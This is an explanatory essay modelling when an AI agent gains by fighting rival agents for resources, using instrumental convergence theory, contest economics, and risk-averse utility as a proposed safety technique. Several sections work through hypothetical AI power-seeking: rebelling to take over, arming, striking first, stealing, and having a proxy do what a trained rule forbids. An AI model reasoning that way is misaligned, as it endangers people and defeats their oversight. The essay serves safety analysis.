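# When fighting costs an AI agent more than it gains: conflict avoidance as an instrumental value

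## Why an agent that wants resources might avoid fighting for them

Conflict avoidance has instrumental value for an agent when staying out of a fight serves its other goals better than fighting would. In a hypothetical case, two AI agents each run a data center beside the same river. One plays chess, the other designs batteries, and both want the electricity from the only dam upstream. The chess player could wreck its neighbour's control system and take the whole supply, share the supply and run on half, or move to a smaller solar farm two valleys away that nobody else wants. The battery designer has the same options. Attacking might double the chess player's supply compared with sharing, but it might also burn out the turbines or lead to the destruction of the chess player's own computers.

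Both machines are goal-directed agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes such agents roughly as systems that have goals and beliefs about the outside world and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. He notes that a language model on its own fits this description poorly, but that it fits better once a developer wraps it in software that turns a user's request into a plan, carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model.

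Conflict, or fighting, means trying to take or keep resources by damaging, disabling or destroying another agent. Avoidance means choosing an alternative to fighting, such as leaving, sharing, trading, bargaining or waiting. An agent that avoids conflict may still get most of what it wanted. Something has instrumental value when it is worth having as a means to something else, as a train ticket is for someone who needs to travel.

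The chess player can compare fighting with sharing by calculating the expected value of each, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the whole supply is worth 100 to it and half is worth 50, and it has a 60% chance of winning a fight and gets nothing if it loses. The expected value of fighting is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, compared with 50 for sharing. But this calculation leaves out the damage a fight causes. If that damage lowers the expected value of fighting by more than 10, sharing is better.

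Electricity may also be a poor measure of what the agent cares about. Utility measures how well an outcome serves an agent's final goals, the things it values for their own sakes, and expected utility is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If half the supply can run nearly every chess program the agent has, it might have a utility of 0.95, on a scale where having no electricity scores 0 and having the whole supply scores 1. Fighting then has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0.95 for sharing, before counting any damage from the fight.

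### Why most goals favour both survival and resources

The two machines have nothing in common except that they want the same electricity. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro based a general argument on this kind of overlap. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, which he called drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He chose a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless.

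The argument starts with consistency. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and other agents can exploit it. As Omohundro (2009) explained in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, a system that can rewrite itself has reason to repair such flaws. The end point of these repairs is an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own proofs but doubts that the threat of exploitation justifies it. Similarly, Bostrom (2012) observed in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs if it expects to meet no clever bookmakers. However, the rest of the argument needs only an agent that weighs outcomes reasonably well, even if it isn't perfectly consistent.

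A robot that wants to play chess has a reason to stay plugged in, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't play when unplugged. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extended this reasoning from destruction to damage and the loss of resources. The robot would harden its body and keep copies of its data in several places. It would also have a reason to acquire resources, since more computing power would improve its chess and money would buy chess books and tutors. Nearly any other goal also requires space, time, matter and usable energy. These are finite, so whatever one agent uses is unavailable to others.

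The robot's final goal therefore gives it a reason to survive and a reason to acquire resources. These reasons don't conflict when it buys books, but attacking the neighbour to gain resources would put its survival at risk. Survival doesn't automatically take priority, because it too matters only for the chess it makes possible. The robot has to compare the chess it could expect to play after an attack, counting defeats as well as victories, with the chess it could expect to play on half the supply with its machines intact. The possibility of defeat weighs heavily against attacking, because a destroyed robot loses not only the dam but every game it would have played with what it already owned. Yet survival can also be a reason to attack. If half the supply is too little to keep the robot running and the solar farm has failed, refusing to fight ends its chess as surely as losing would.

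Omohundro's writings describe pressures on AI systems both to take resources by force and to avoid fighting. His 2013 account lists the ways a system might take what others have, "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", without comparing how many resources each would use. Four years earlier, in the abstract of a talk, *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) imagined rivals that each make their physical structure so complicated that the other must waste resources merely to sense and model it. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction", and argued that because it drains all sides, it gives them an incentive to set up a peaceful arrangement instead. He added that weaker agents might be able to live alongside stronger ones, since posing a hard problem seems to be easier than solving it (this rests on P ≠ NP, an unproven conjecture in computer science). But an incentive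 to make peace doesn't guarantee it. In a 2008 talk on AI and human morality, Omohundro also warned that a side that gets a powerful weapon first may want to strike before its rival catches up.

The incentive to avoid waste does not depend on shared aims. In the same 2008 talk he cited cheetahs and gazelles, whose aims have little in common. Both lose from a chase if the gazelle escapes. Some gazelles leap high in the air instead of running when they see a cheetah. Leaping uses energy and time that a slow gazelle could not spare, so the cheetah chases the others.

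### How much instrumental convergence predicts

Bostrom developed Omohundro's drives into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain sub-goals, such as survival and resource acquisition, because these would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and noted that we don't say people have a drive to file their tax returns, though they have instrumental reasons to do it.

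Bostrom's strongest claims about acquiring resources concern an agent with no serious rivals. Such an agent could build one self-copying probe and, through its copies, gather resources across much of the universe. Bostrom was much more guarded about agents that compete with others of similar power. He wrote that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for them, and that strategic considerations complicate their reasons for doing so "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". The two machines on the river are competitors of this kind, so they fall within the part of the problem he left open.

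Tarsney gives a formal reason for caution in predicting whether an agent that wants resources will fight for them. He models an agent with unknown final goals as having a randomly drawn utility function, and asks which options most such agents would prefer. He finds that power, the ability to bring about outcomes one values, is a convergent goal, but he proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every pair of options. This might matter in the dam example. The chess player should share, because half the supply scores 0.95 and fighting scores only 0.6. Suppose that the battery designer has a furnace that barely lights on half power, so that half the supply scores 0.1. It should fight at the same odds. Someone who knew only that both agents want resources could not predict which would attack. Tarsney expects convergence to predict more when an agent has a good chance of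 gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is far from the situation of an agent facing a roughly even fight against an equal.

The list of convergent goals may also be shorter than Omohundro and Bostrom thought. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) reports a finding by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that, if one assumes little about who designed an agent and why, the case holds for only a few goals: keeping options open, keeping one's current aims, and leaving less of the future to chance. Acquiring resources is not among them. A fight leaves much to chance, so these goals might favour sharing, although an agent could also fight now to face less uncertainty later.

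### Peace as a means, as an end and as a rule

Usefulness is only part of what motivates an agent. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

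The chess player leaves its neighbour alone only because it would lose more than it gained by attacking, and it would attack if that changed. Bostrom gave the example of an agent whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It may cooperate with people for years, but if it comes to expect more digits from destroying them, it will immediately stop cooperating. He concluded that designers should not rely on instrumental reasons to keep a very powerful agent safe. The danger is smaller when victory is doubtful, because poor odds also weaken the motive to fight, as Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*.

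An agent might instead value peace, or its neighbour's welfare, for its own sake. Harming the neighbour would then lower the agent's own utility, even if the neighbour could no longer defend itself. A large enough gain could still outweigh that loss; Thorstad admits that he sometimes bends his own scruples. A third possibility is that training has instilled a rule against harm, which the agent follows without working out whether an attack would benefit it. Such a rule can hold even when a calculation would favour attacking, but it may have gaps. Omohundro suggested that a system with a built-in revulsion to modifying itself might build a proxy to do the forbidden computation. He was discussing self-improvement, and extending his point to violence is a guess, but a rule that forbids an agent to attack does not obviously forbid it to arrange for someone else to attack.

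The three look the same from outside as long as an agent would lose more than it gains by fighting. A system's statements about itself do little to tell them apart. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine itself a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad takes this as a sign that such models grasp the moral reasons. That seems fair, but a refusal in conversation could come from a value or from a trained rule, and it is weak evidence of what the same model would do if it could act.

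The difference matters to anyone trying to keep the peace because some remedies change an agent's goals and others change its incentives. Omohundro recommended both building cooperative goals into the systems and surrounding them with laws and enforcement. Enforcement makes attacking less worthwhile, so it can restrain even an agent that cares only about chess, as long as the enforcer stays strong enough to deter it.

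### Avoiding a fight without leaving others alone

An agent can avoid costly fights without respecting what belongs to others. If the chess player decides against an attack, it might still tap the battery designer's cable at night, or trick the designer into selling its share for next to nothing. Neither would damage the designer's machines, so neither is a fight in the sense defined above. An agent that cares only about the cost of fighting would object to them only because the designer might find out and retaliate.

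An agent that avoids fights only because of what it would lose in them has no reason to spare an owner who cannot resist. Thorstad describes a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe and tries to maximise total utility across them. The agent is willing to drain a region whose condition it doesn't care about, and it strictly prefers to do so when it can gain more utility by moving the resources elsewhere. The region cannot fight back, because what happens there depends only on its present state and the agent's action. Thorstad objects that models of this kind leave out moral understanding and motivation, which real systems may have. The model is still a fair picture of an agent that lacks them.

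### The questions to answer, in order

Whether the chess player should attack therefore depends on the circumstances, which can be judged by working through seven questions. The first gives a provisional answer, and any of the other six can overturn it.

1. What are the odds of winning, and what does the fight cost? The costs include damage to the dam, what even a winner pays, and what a loser forfeits beyond the prize. The comparison is with the best course open without a fight, which may be the solar farm.
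2. How does the agent feel about risk? Two agents facing the same odds can choose differently if one would take a certain half over a gamble with a higher average. It also matters whether the agent cares what its rival gains or loses.
3. What strategies do the opponents follow? Backing down works well against a neighbour that would also rather share, and badly against one that attacks whenever it meets no resistance.
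4. Is there a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting? If there is, they still have to find it, and each may be hiding how strong it is.
5. How will the balance change? If the battery designer adds machines every month, a deal that it would honour today may mean little next year, and an early attack starts to look attractive.
6. What could the two gain from trade? The battery designer's products could store the dam's output overnight, and a wrecked neighbour sells no batteries.
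7. How wide is the gap in power? An agent that can win at almost no cost, or that can restore itself from a copy after a defeat, has lost much of its reason to hold back.

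## How to work out whether a single fight pays

The earlier calculation for the dam compared a 60% chance of getting the whole supply with a guaranteed half, but left out the damage a fight causes. Including that damage requires three more numbers.

Write V for the value of the whole supply and p for the chess player's chance of winning it. The fight destroys a share d of the supply, so a winner collects only (1 − d)V. A loser collects nothing and also loses L, which covers the machines and other holdings it had before the fight and everything it would have done with them afterwards. The chess player also pays a cost c whether it wins or loses. The expected value of fighting is then:

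p(1 − d)V − (1 − p)L − c

Fighting pays when this exceeds a, the value of the best course open to the chess player without a fight. Adding L and c to both sides of that comparison turns it into p(1 − d)V + pL > a + c + L. Dividing by (1 − d)V + L gives the break-even probability, the chance of winning above which fighting is the better choice:

p* = (a + c + L) / ((1 − d)V + L)

The denominator is the difference in value between winning and losing. The numerator is the sum of what the agent passes up by fighting (a), what it uses up in the fight (c) and what it puts at risk (L).

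In an invented example, the whole supply is worth V = 100. Fighting would wreck a fifth of it, so d = 0.2, and would use up computing time and equipment worth c = 10. If defeated, the chess player would lose machines and future games worth L = 60. The battery designer refuses to share, so the best alternative to fighting is the solar farm, worth a = 30 after subtracting the resources needed to move there. The break-even probability of winning is (30 + 10 + 60) / (80 + 60) = 100/140, or about 0.71.

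With a 60% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 60 − 10 = 14, less than half of what the solar farm offers. The chess player should move to the solar farm, even though it would probably win the fight.

All these figures measure changes from the chess player's position before the fight, so its existing machines appear only in L. L would be smaller if the chess player could still retreat to the solar farm after losing. The rule also assumes that the agent cares only about average outcomes. An agent that dislikes gambles needs better odds than p*.

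### Where the numbers come from

To find a, the agent has to estimate the value of every peaceful option and use the highest. If the battery designer changed its mind and offered half the supply, a would rise to 50 and p* to 0.86. V is the difference the prize would make to the agent's final goal for as long as the agent could expect to hold it.

The best-documented evidence on d and c comes from wars. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) cites Benmelech and Monteiro's study of 115 conflicts. Over the ten years after a conflict began, the countries involved lost a cumulative 13% of GDP on average, compared with similar countries that had no conflict. In civil wars the loss was 20%. These percentages can't be used directly as d, because they combine damage to whatever the sides were fighting over with the cost of the fighting and losses elsewhere. Losses also vary widely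 around these averages. Miguel and Roland found that within 25 years the heavily bombed regions of Vietnam were no poorer than the rest of the country.

A strong side incurs c too. Stiglitz and Bilmes, whom Skaperdas and Vaidya also cite, estimate that the Iraq and Afghanistan wars cost the United States alone 4 to 6 trillion dollars, or 25% to 40% of its GDP at the time. Money already spent on weapons doesn't belong in c, because staying out of the fight won't recover it. If the chess player had bought all its equipment last year, c would be 0 and p* would fall to 0.64. So an agent that has already armed can gain from attacking at worse odds than one that hasn't.

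L is easy to underrate because much of it lies in the future. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) models animal contests that end when one side gives up or dies, and identifies the balance between the value of the resource and the value of the future as one important factor. L is large for an animal with many breeding seasons ahead and very small for one in its last season. By the same reasoning, an AI agent has a small L if it expects its operator to delete it next week or if it has a good backup.

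The chance of winning is probably the hardest term to estimate. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) knew of no empirical estimates of how weapons translate into victories when they surveyed the field in *Economics of Conflict*. An agent can learn something about its chances by testing its opponent. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) examines a contest in which animals can find out who is stronger only by fighting. Natural selection favours short contests of this kind if the losses from fighting are large relative to the value of the resource, if each round reveals a lot about fighting ability, or if the two animals are very unequal. A short fight can therefore be worthwhile, provided that the agent stops once it has learned who is stronger.

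Errors in p are expensive. In the dam example, overestimating p by ten percentage points makes fighting look 14 units better than it is.

### Which number matters most

The table shows what happens to the break-even probability of 0.71 when one term changes and the others stay put.

| Term | Starting value | p* if the term halves | p* if the term doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize (V) | 100 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
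| Best alternative (a) | 30 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Share destroyed (d) | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Loss on defeat (L) | 60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Cost paid either way (c) | 10 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The value of the prize has the largest effect, followed by the best alternative. This ranking partly reflects the starting values, since doubling a small value adds little. Per unit, a and c matter most among the factors against fighting. One more unit of either raises p* by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for L, because the agent gives up a and incurs c whenever it fights but loses L only if it is beaten.

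For the same reason, L alone can never rule out a fight that a sure winner would want. As L grows, p* approaches 1 without reaching it. But if a + c is at least as large as (1 − d)V, even a guaranteed victory is no better than staying out. In the example, the surviving prize is worth 80, so no odds could justify an attack once a + c reached 80. This is a good first check, because if a fight fails it, the agent doesn't need to estimate p or L.

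### Mistakes that lead to bad fights

*Theorizing about conflict* (Hirshleifer, 1995) traces the choice between conflict and settlement to preferences, opportunities and perceptions. Even an agent with a good solar farm can choose wrongly if it misperceives its situation.

If the chess player counts only the prize, it multiplies 100 by 0.6 and gets 60, twice the value of the solar farm. It therefore attacks, even though the fight's true expected value is 14.

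The agent might instead include every cost but compare the result with zero instead of a, so the attack looks profitable because 14 is more than 0. Setting a to 0 lowers the break-even probability to 0.5, so the chess player would attack at any probability between 0.5 and 0.71 and do worse, on average, than if it had moved. An agent can also make the opposite mistake of comparing the fight with a peaceful option that doesn't exist, such as an even split that the battery designer doesn't intend to honour.

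A third agent may be waiting to take the dam from a weakened winner. If the winner has a one-in-four chance of losing everything it has just won, the prize is worth 60 on average instead of 80, and p* rises to 0.83. Retaliation by the loser's allies would have a similar effect. The danger also builds up over a series of fights. An agent that only enters fights it has an 80% chance of winning has about a one-in-three chance of winning five in a row, so if a single defeat would destroy it, it probably won't survive all five.

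Looking further ahead can also favour fighting. If moving to the solar farm would encourage the battery designer to try to take that too, the farm might be worth only 10. The break-even probability would then be 0.57, and the chess player, with its 60% chance of winning, should fight. Winning may also bring more than the prize. *Fighting against the odds* (Mehlum and Moene, 2005) studies struggles in which the winner gains an edge in the next struggle, as a government does by controlling the army and the police. V has to include that edge, which may make a fight worth having even if the prize alone would not.

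### When the odds depend on what each side spends

So far p has been a fixed number, but the chess player can improve its chances by putting more computers into the attack, and the battery designer can do the same in defence. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. Gordon Tullock introduced the most common one in work on rent-seeking, in which firms or lobbies spend money competing for favours. If the chess player spends x and the battery designer spends y, the chess player's chance of winning is:

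p = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the conflict. Luck matters a lot when m is low, while a modest lead in force nearly decides the fight when m is high. If the chess player spends 20 and its rival spends 10, the player's chance of winning is 59% when m = 0.5, 67% when m = 1 and 89% when m = 3.

In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived this formula from a short list of axioms. The key axiom, applied to conflict, is that the odds between two sides depend only on their own weapons, not on a bystander's. Other versions give one side an advantage, such as better technology or favourable ground, so equal spending no longer gives equal odds.

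Suppose for now that the prize is 100, m = 1, fighting destroys nothing, and the loser forfeits only what it spent. The chess player's expected gain is 100x/(x + y) − x. Each small increase in effort raises its chance of winning at a rate of y/(x + y)², so it should add effort until one more unit adds only one unit of expected prize, which happens when 100y/(x + y)² = 1. For the battery designer, the condition is 100x/(x + y)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if x = y, which reduces them to 100/(4x) = 1, so each side spends 25. Each then has an even chance of winning 100, which is worth 50, so its expected gain after subtracting effort is 25.

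An even split without weapons would have given each of them 50. Together they have spent half the value of the prize on weapons, and their odds are the same as if neither had armed.

Neither side can do better by cutting its spending alone. If both spent only 10, each would net 40, but the chess player could then raise its spending to 22 and net 47, leaving its rival with 21. The rival would respond, and the only stable outcome is for each to spend 25. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

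Greater decisiveness increases the waste, because each extra unit of force improves a side's odds by more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each side spends m/4 of the prize, where m measures decisiveness. With a prize of 100 and m = 0.5, each side spends 12.5 and nets 37.5. They state the result for m up to 1, but the same algebra works up to m = 2, where the two sides together spend the whole prize and net nothing.

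A side with a moderate advantage can still do worse by fighting than by splitting the supply equally. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* give formulas for this case. Suppose m = 1 and the chess player would win 60% of the time at equal spending. Both sides then spend 24, and on average the chess player nets 36 and its rival 16, which is less than either would get from half the supply.

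These sums still leave out destruction and the loss on defeat. With evenly matched sides, and d = 0.2 and L = 60 from the running example, the gap between winning and losing grows from 100 to 140. Each side now spends a quarter of that, 35, and its expected result is 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60 − 35 = −25. So a larger loss on defeat gives an agent more reason to avoid a fight, but also more reason to spend heavily once it is in one. The chess player should leave for the solar farm if it can. Otherwise it should arm, because an expected loss of 25 is better than losing 60 when attacked unarmed.

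### How much arming wastes in practice

Skaperdas (2006) lists three ways conflict harms an economy: it takes resources away from production, destroys resources, and changes the incentives to invest and innovate. Arming takes resources away from production even if nobody fights. The world spent more than 2 trillion dollars on its armed forces in 2023, about 2.3% of world GDP, according to figures that Skaperdas and Vaidya cite.

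They argue that the costs of conflict far exceed the losses economists usually worry about, which they put at 0.5% to 2.48% of GDP for tax distortions and at most 0.2% for trade restrictions. Military spending alone doesn't support that claim for taxes, since at 2.3% of GDP it falls inside the range. Their case depends on adding wars, organised crime and other costs of conflict. Military spending is waste compared with a world in which everyone could disarm and trust the others to stay disarmed, but some of it presumably deters attacks that would cost a country more than it saved by disarming alone.

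### Can two unarmed agents stay that way?

With Tullock's formula they can't. If neither side has spent anything and they share the prize, the smallest expenditure by one of them lifts its chance from 50% to 100%. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a crucial flaw, because peace and surrender do happen. He proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

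p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and k measures how much a given lead in force matters. Under this formula, an agent that spends nothing still has some chance of success. In Hirshleifer's example, with k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, neither has any reason to arm first, and each keeps 50, half the prize's value.

He also worked out a case in which one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side spends about 66 on the fight and the second spends nothing. The second side still keeps a 6.7% share, worth about 7 to it. Matching its rival's effort would have given it an even chance, worth 50, but would have meant spending 66, so it does better by submitting.

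Whether avoidance is safe therefore depends partly on the kind of fight. Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit clashes on open ground, with full information and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference formula to fit fights where there are refuges, information is poor, and winners get exhausted or distracted. A fight over a dam with a single control room is probably closer to the first kind, since whoever holds the room controls the dam. A fight over computers scattered across many hidden sites seems closer to the second.

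### The paradox of power

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of what they own into fighting. The side with more resources therefore can't count on winning more of what the two are fighting over.

*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) implements the model in code and sets out its equations. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and each side's share depends on both sides' fighting efforts, according to Tullock's formula.

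Suppose the chess player has 140 units of resources and the battery designer 60, both are equally productive, and m = 1. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's solution for this case, each side spends half the average of their resources, or 50 units, on arms. They spend the same amount because they face the same pool and the same trade-off, but that amount is 83% of the battery designer's resources and only 36% of the chess player's. Production falls from 200 to 100, and each side gets 50, even though the chess player started with more than twice as much.

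The battery designer has caught up, but it still ends up with less than the 60 it would have kept if nobody could have taken anything. When decisiveness is lower, at m = 0.5, each side spends only 33, the pool is 133, and each gets 67. The battery designer now gains from the conflict, so it has no selfish reason to accept a peace in which each side keeps what it owns. The richer side, which falls from 140 to 67, would give up a good deal for that peace.

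Being more productive can also put an agent at a disadvantage in a fight. In the same model, an agent four times as productive as its rival gives up four times as much output for each unit it moves into arms. When m = 1, it therefore arms half as heavily as its rival and has only a one-in-three chance of winning the pool.

The plainest limit on the paradox is that a very poor side runs out of resources. *Contest Models of War* considers a prize that, like the dam, lies outside both sides' holdings. With equal fighting skill and m = 1, the two sides do equally well as long as the poorer one controls resources worth at least a quarter of the prize, which is what it needs to spend. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the battery designer has only 9. The battery designer spends all 9, and the chess player spends 21 and wins 70% of the time. On average, the chess player nets 49 and the battery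 designer nets 21.

High decisiveness also favours the richer side. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when decisiveness is high enough. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version of the common-pool model, when m = 1, the two sides end up equal only if the poorer has more than a third of the richer one's resources. That fraction rises with m. *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups* (2014) extends the question to contests between groups, where one group dies out once the fighting between them is decisive enough.

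Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the paradox may also fail if each side's production has diminishing returns. Before a small agent relies on the paradox to hold its own against a large one, it should check how much it can put into fighting and how strongly an advantage in force affects the outcome.

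## How attitudes to risk and to a rival's losses change the answer

The break-even formula treats every unit of electricity as equally valuable. But if the chess player can run nearly all its programs on half the supply, the first half is worth far more to it than the second.

In a simpler case than the dam, an agent can take 10 units for certain or fight for 100 and get nothing if it loses. If it wins with probability p, fighting brings in 100p units on average, which is more than 10 whenever p is above 0.10. But an agent that maximises expected utility compares what those units would do for its goals. If u(x) is the utility of x units and u(0) = 0, it fights when p × u(100) is greater than u(10), so its break-even probability is u(10)/u(100).

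| Utility of x units | Shape of the curve | u(10) | u(100) | Fights when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | linear | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| √x | concave | 3.16 | 10 | 0.32 |
| x² | convex | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| x up to 10, then flat | capped | 10 | 10 | no p below 1 |

An agent with a concave utility curve, which flattens as resources grow, is risk-averse: it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. With square-root utility, an even chance of 100 units or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. A certain 25 units has the same utility, so the agent would take any sure offer above 25 over this gamble, even though the gamble averages 50. An agent with a convex curve, which gets steeper, is risk-seeking. With squared utility, it would turn down a certain 70 units for the same gamble. The capped agent can use only 10 units, so it could lose something by fighting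 but would gain nothing.

The same utility curves also change the break-even probability of winning at the dam. Suppose the chess player starts with holdings worth 70. A fight uses up 10 of this, and a defeat destroys the other 60. The chess player ends up with 140 if it fights and wins, 0 if it fights and loses, and 100 if it moves to the solar farm. With linear utility, the break-even probability is 100/140, or 0.71, as before. It rises to 0.85 with square-root utility and falls to 0.51 with squared utility. At a 60% chance of winning, the chess player therefore attacks only if it is risk-seeking, with squared utility.

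An agent's existing wealth also affects its willingness to fight. If an agent with square-root utility has 1,000 units safely stored, the choice between a certain 10 and a fight for 100 covers only a short, nearly straight stretch of its utility curve. Its break-even probability drops from 0.32 to 0.10, about the same as for a linear agent. So an agent that is cautious when poor may become willing to fight over small prizes once it is rich.

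### Why many goals lead to caution

In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, a 2011 abstract, Carl Shulman argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to be risk-averse about resources. He called this a convergent result, in the same sense that survival is a convergent goal. The abstract doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that agents put their first resources to the best use they can find and later ones to less valuable uses. A battery designer tests its most promising chemistry first and its hundredth most promising much later. Some goals can also be completed, after which more resources add nothing.

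Shulman accepted that a powerful enough AI system could seize what it wanted. He focused on systems that might win a conflict with people but would be seriously unsure of winning. He argued that risk aversion would favour accepting credible offers of cooperation unless such a system thought it was very likely to succeed.

His 2010 paper turns on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with the utilities of winning and losing a conflict. Shulman proposed that people make credible commitments to narrow the gap between cooperation and successful aggression. In the terms used here, an agent should fight only if its chance of winning exceeds

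(utility of peace − utility of defeat) / (utility of victory − utility of defeat)

A concave curve shrinks the gap between peace and victory, which pushes this fraction towards 1. A better offer of peace does the same.

### When utility is linear or has a ceiling

Shulman allowed for "a narrow class of exceptions" to convergent risk aversion, but the abstract doesn't list them. Linear utility is an obvious candidate. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill give an extreme example in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). An AI wants as many paperclips as possible, each extra unit of resources makes one more paperclip, and the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. Rebelling is therefore worth half the universe, and the AI wouldn't cooperate for less. Such goals may be a small share of all conceivable goals, but they could matter more than their number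 suggests because "as many as possible" is a very natural goal to state.

Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AI systems to have a utility function with a ceiling:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including future income, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. With α = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $400 has 0.98, and no amount reaches 1. A CARA agent makes the same choice between two gambles however much it already owns, so it doesn't take bigger risks as it gets richer.

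Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over and would have nothing if it failed. It thinks people are only 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it. Rebellion is worth at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, however large the prize. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that is equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day.

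The calculation depends much more on how likely the AI thinks it is to be paid than on the size of the offer. If it put that chance at 49%, cooperation could never be worth more than 0.49, and no sum of money would prevent the rebellion. For the same reason, the scheme fails with an AI that is nearly certain to win.

More risk aversion isn't always better. With α = 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.000001, it is almost indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, yet it would cooperate for about $3.94 million, which Forethought considers affordable if the AI's work is valuable enough. An AI can look almost risk-neutral in small gambles and be very cautious about enormous ones. It can also be cautious about small gambles and almost risk-neutral about enormous ones, so small gambles are a poor guide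 to how an AI would treat a chance to seize power.

### When peace is the riskier course

Peace was the safe option in the examples so far, but a neighbour may attack an agent unprovoked. Suppose the chess player believes there is an even chance that the battery designer will destroy it next year. If it waits, it ends up with either 60 units or nothing, an average of 30. If it strikes first, it is sure to win, but the fight leaves it with only 25. A linear agent waits, because 30 exceeds 25. Risk aversion makes an agent with square-root utility attack, because a certain 25 has a utility of 5, while waiting has an expected utility of only 3.9.

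Thornley and MacAskill consider a similar problem. Their AI is strongly averse to a disaster that has a 20% chance of happening and that a successful takeover would prevent. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success would therefore cut the risk to 10%. They argue that the AI could still prefer to cooperate, because it could spend its payment on making the disaster less bad. If cooperating brings a 51% chance of payment, the AI's chance of facing the disaster without any money is 0.49 × 20% = 9.8%, slightly below 10%. Their utility function makes the disaster so much worse without the money than with it that this small difference is enough to make the AI prefer cooperation.

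This answer holds only if the AI could still collect and spend its payment during the disaster. The disaster for the chess player is its own destruction, and money is probably no use to it after that. An agent in its position needs protection from attack, which a payment doesn't provide.

Cooperation can also be risky for an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips in the world, because that number would then depend on other people's unpredictable choices, whereas a takeover would put the AI in control of it. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this risk adds little to the payment needed to make the AI prefer cooperation. In their example, the payment has to buy about 393.2 paperclips instead of 393.0.

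### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

The capped agent in the table is the easiest to keep at peace, since 10 units give it everything it wants. In his 2010 paper, Shulman suggested that if people couldn't build reliably safe AI systems, they might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands they could satisfy with few resources.

The cap makes a large difference only if it is close to what people can offer, so knowing that an AI's wants are limited is of little use without knowing the limit. If the agent's utility rises in a straight line up to 20 units and then stops rising, its break-even probability for the fight over 100 units is 10/20, or 0.5. With a cap at 50, the probability falls to 0.2, and with a cap at 100 or more it is 0.10, the same as with no cap.

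The agent must also want nothing else. Suppose that besides its capped goal, which is worth 1 when fully satisfied, it gains 0.001 in utility from every unit of resources it holds. It then fights for 100 units when its chance of winning is above 0.92, instead of never. If the prize is a million units, winning adds 1,000 in utility, and the agent fights even when its chance of winning is about one in a thousand. Thornley and MacAskill raise a related objection to paying AI systems in points that only their developers control. An AI might care about paperclips as well as points, and the points would not limit how many paperclips it wanted.

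Even an agent with one modest goal may fight to improve its chances of reaching it. Suppose it needs only 10 of 100 units. If peace gives it a 60% chance of getting them and a fight gives it a 70% chance of getting at least that many, it should fight, even though it has no use for the other 90.

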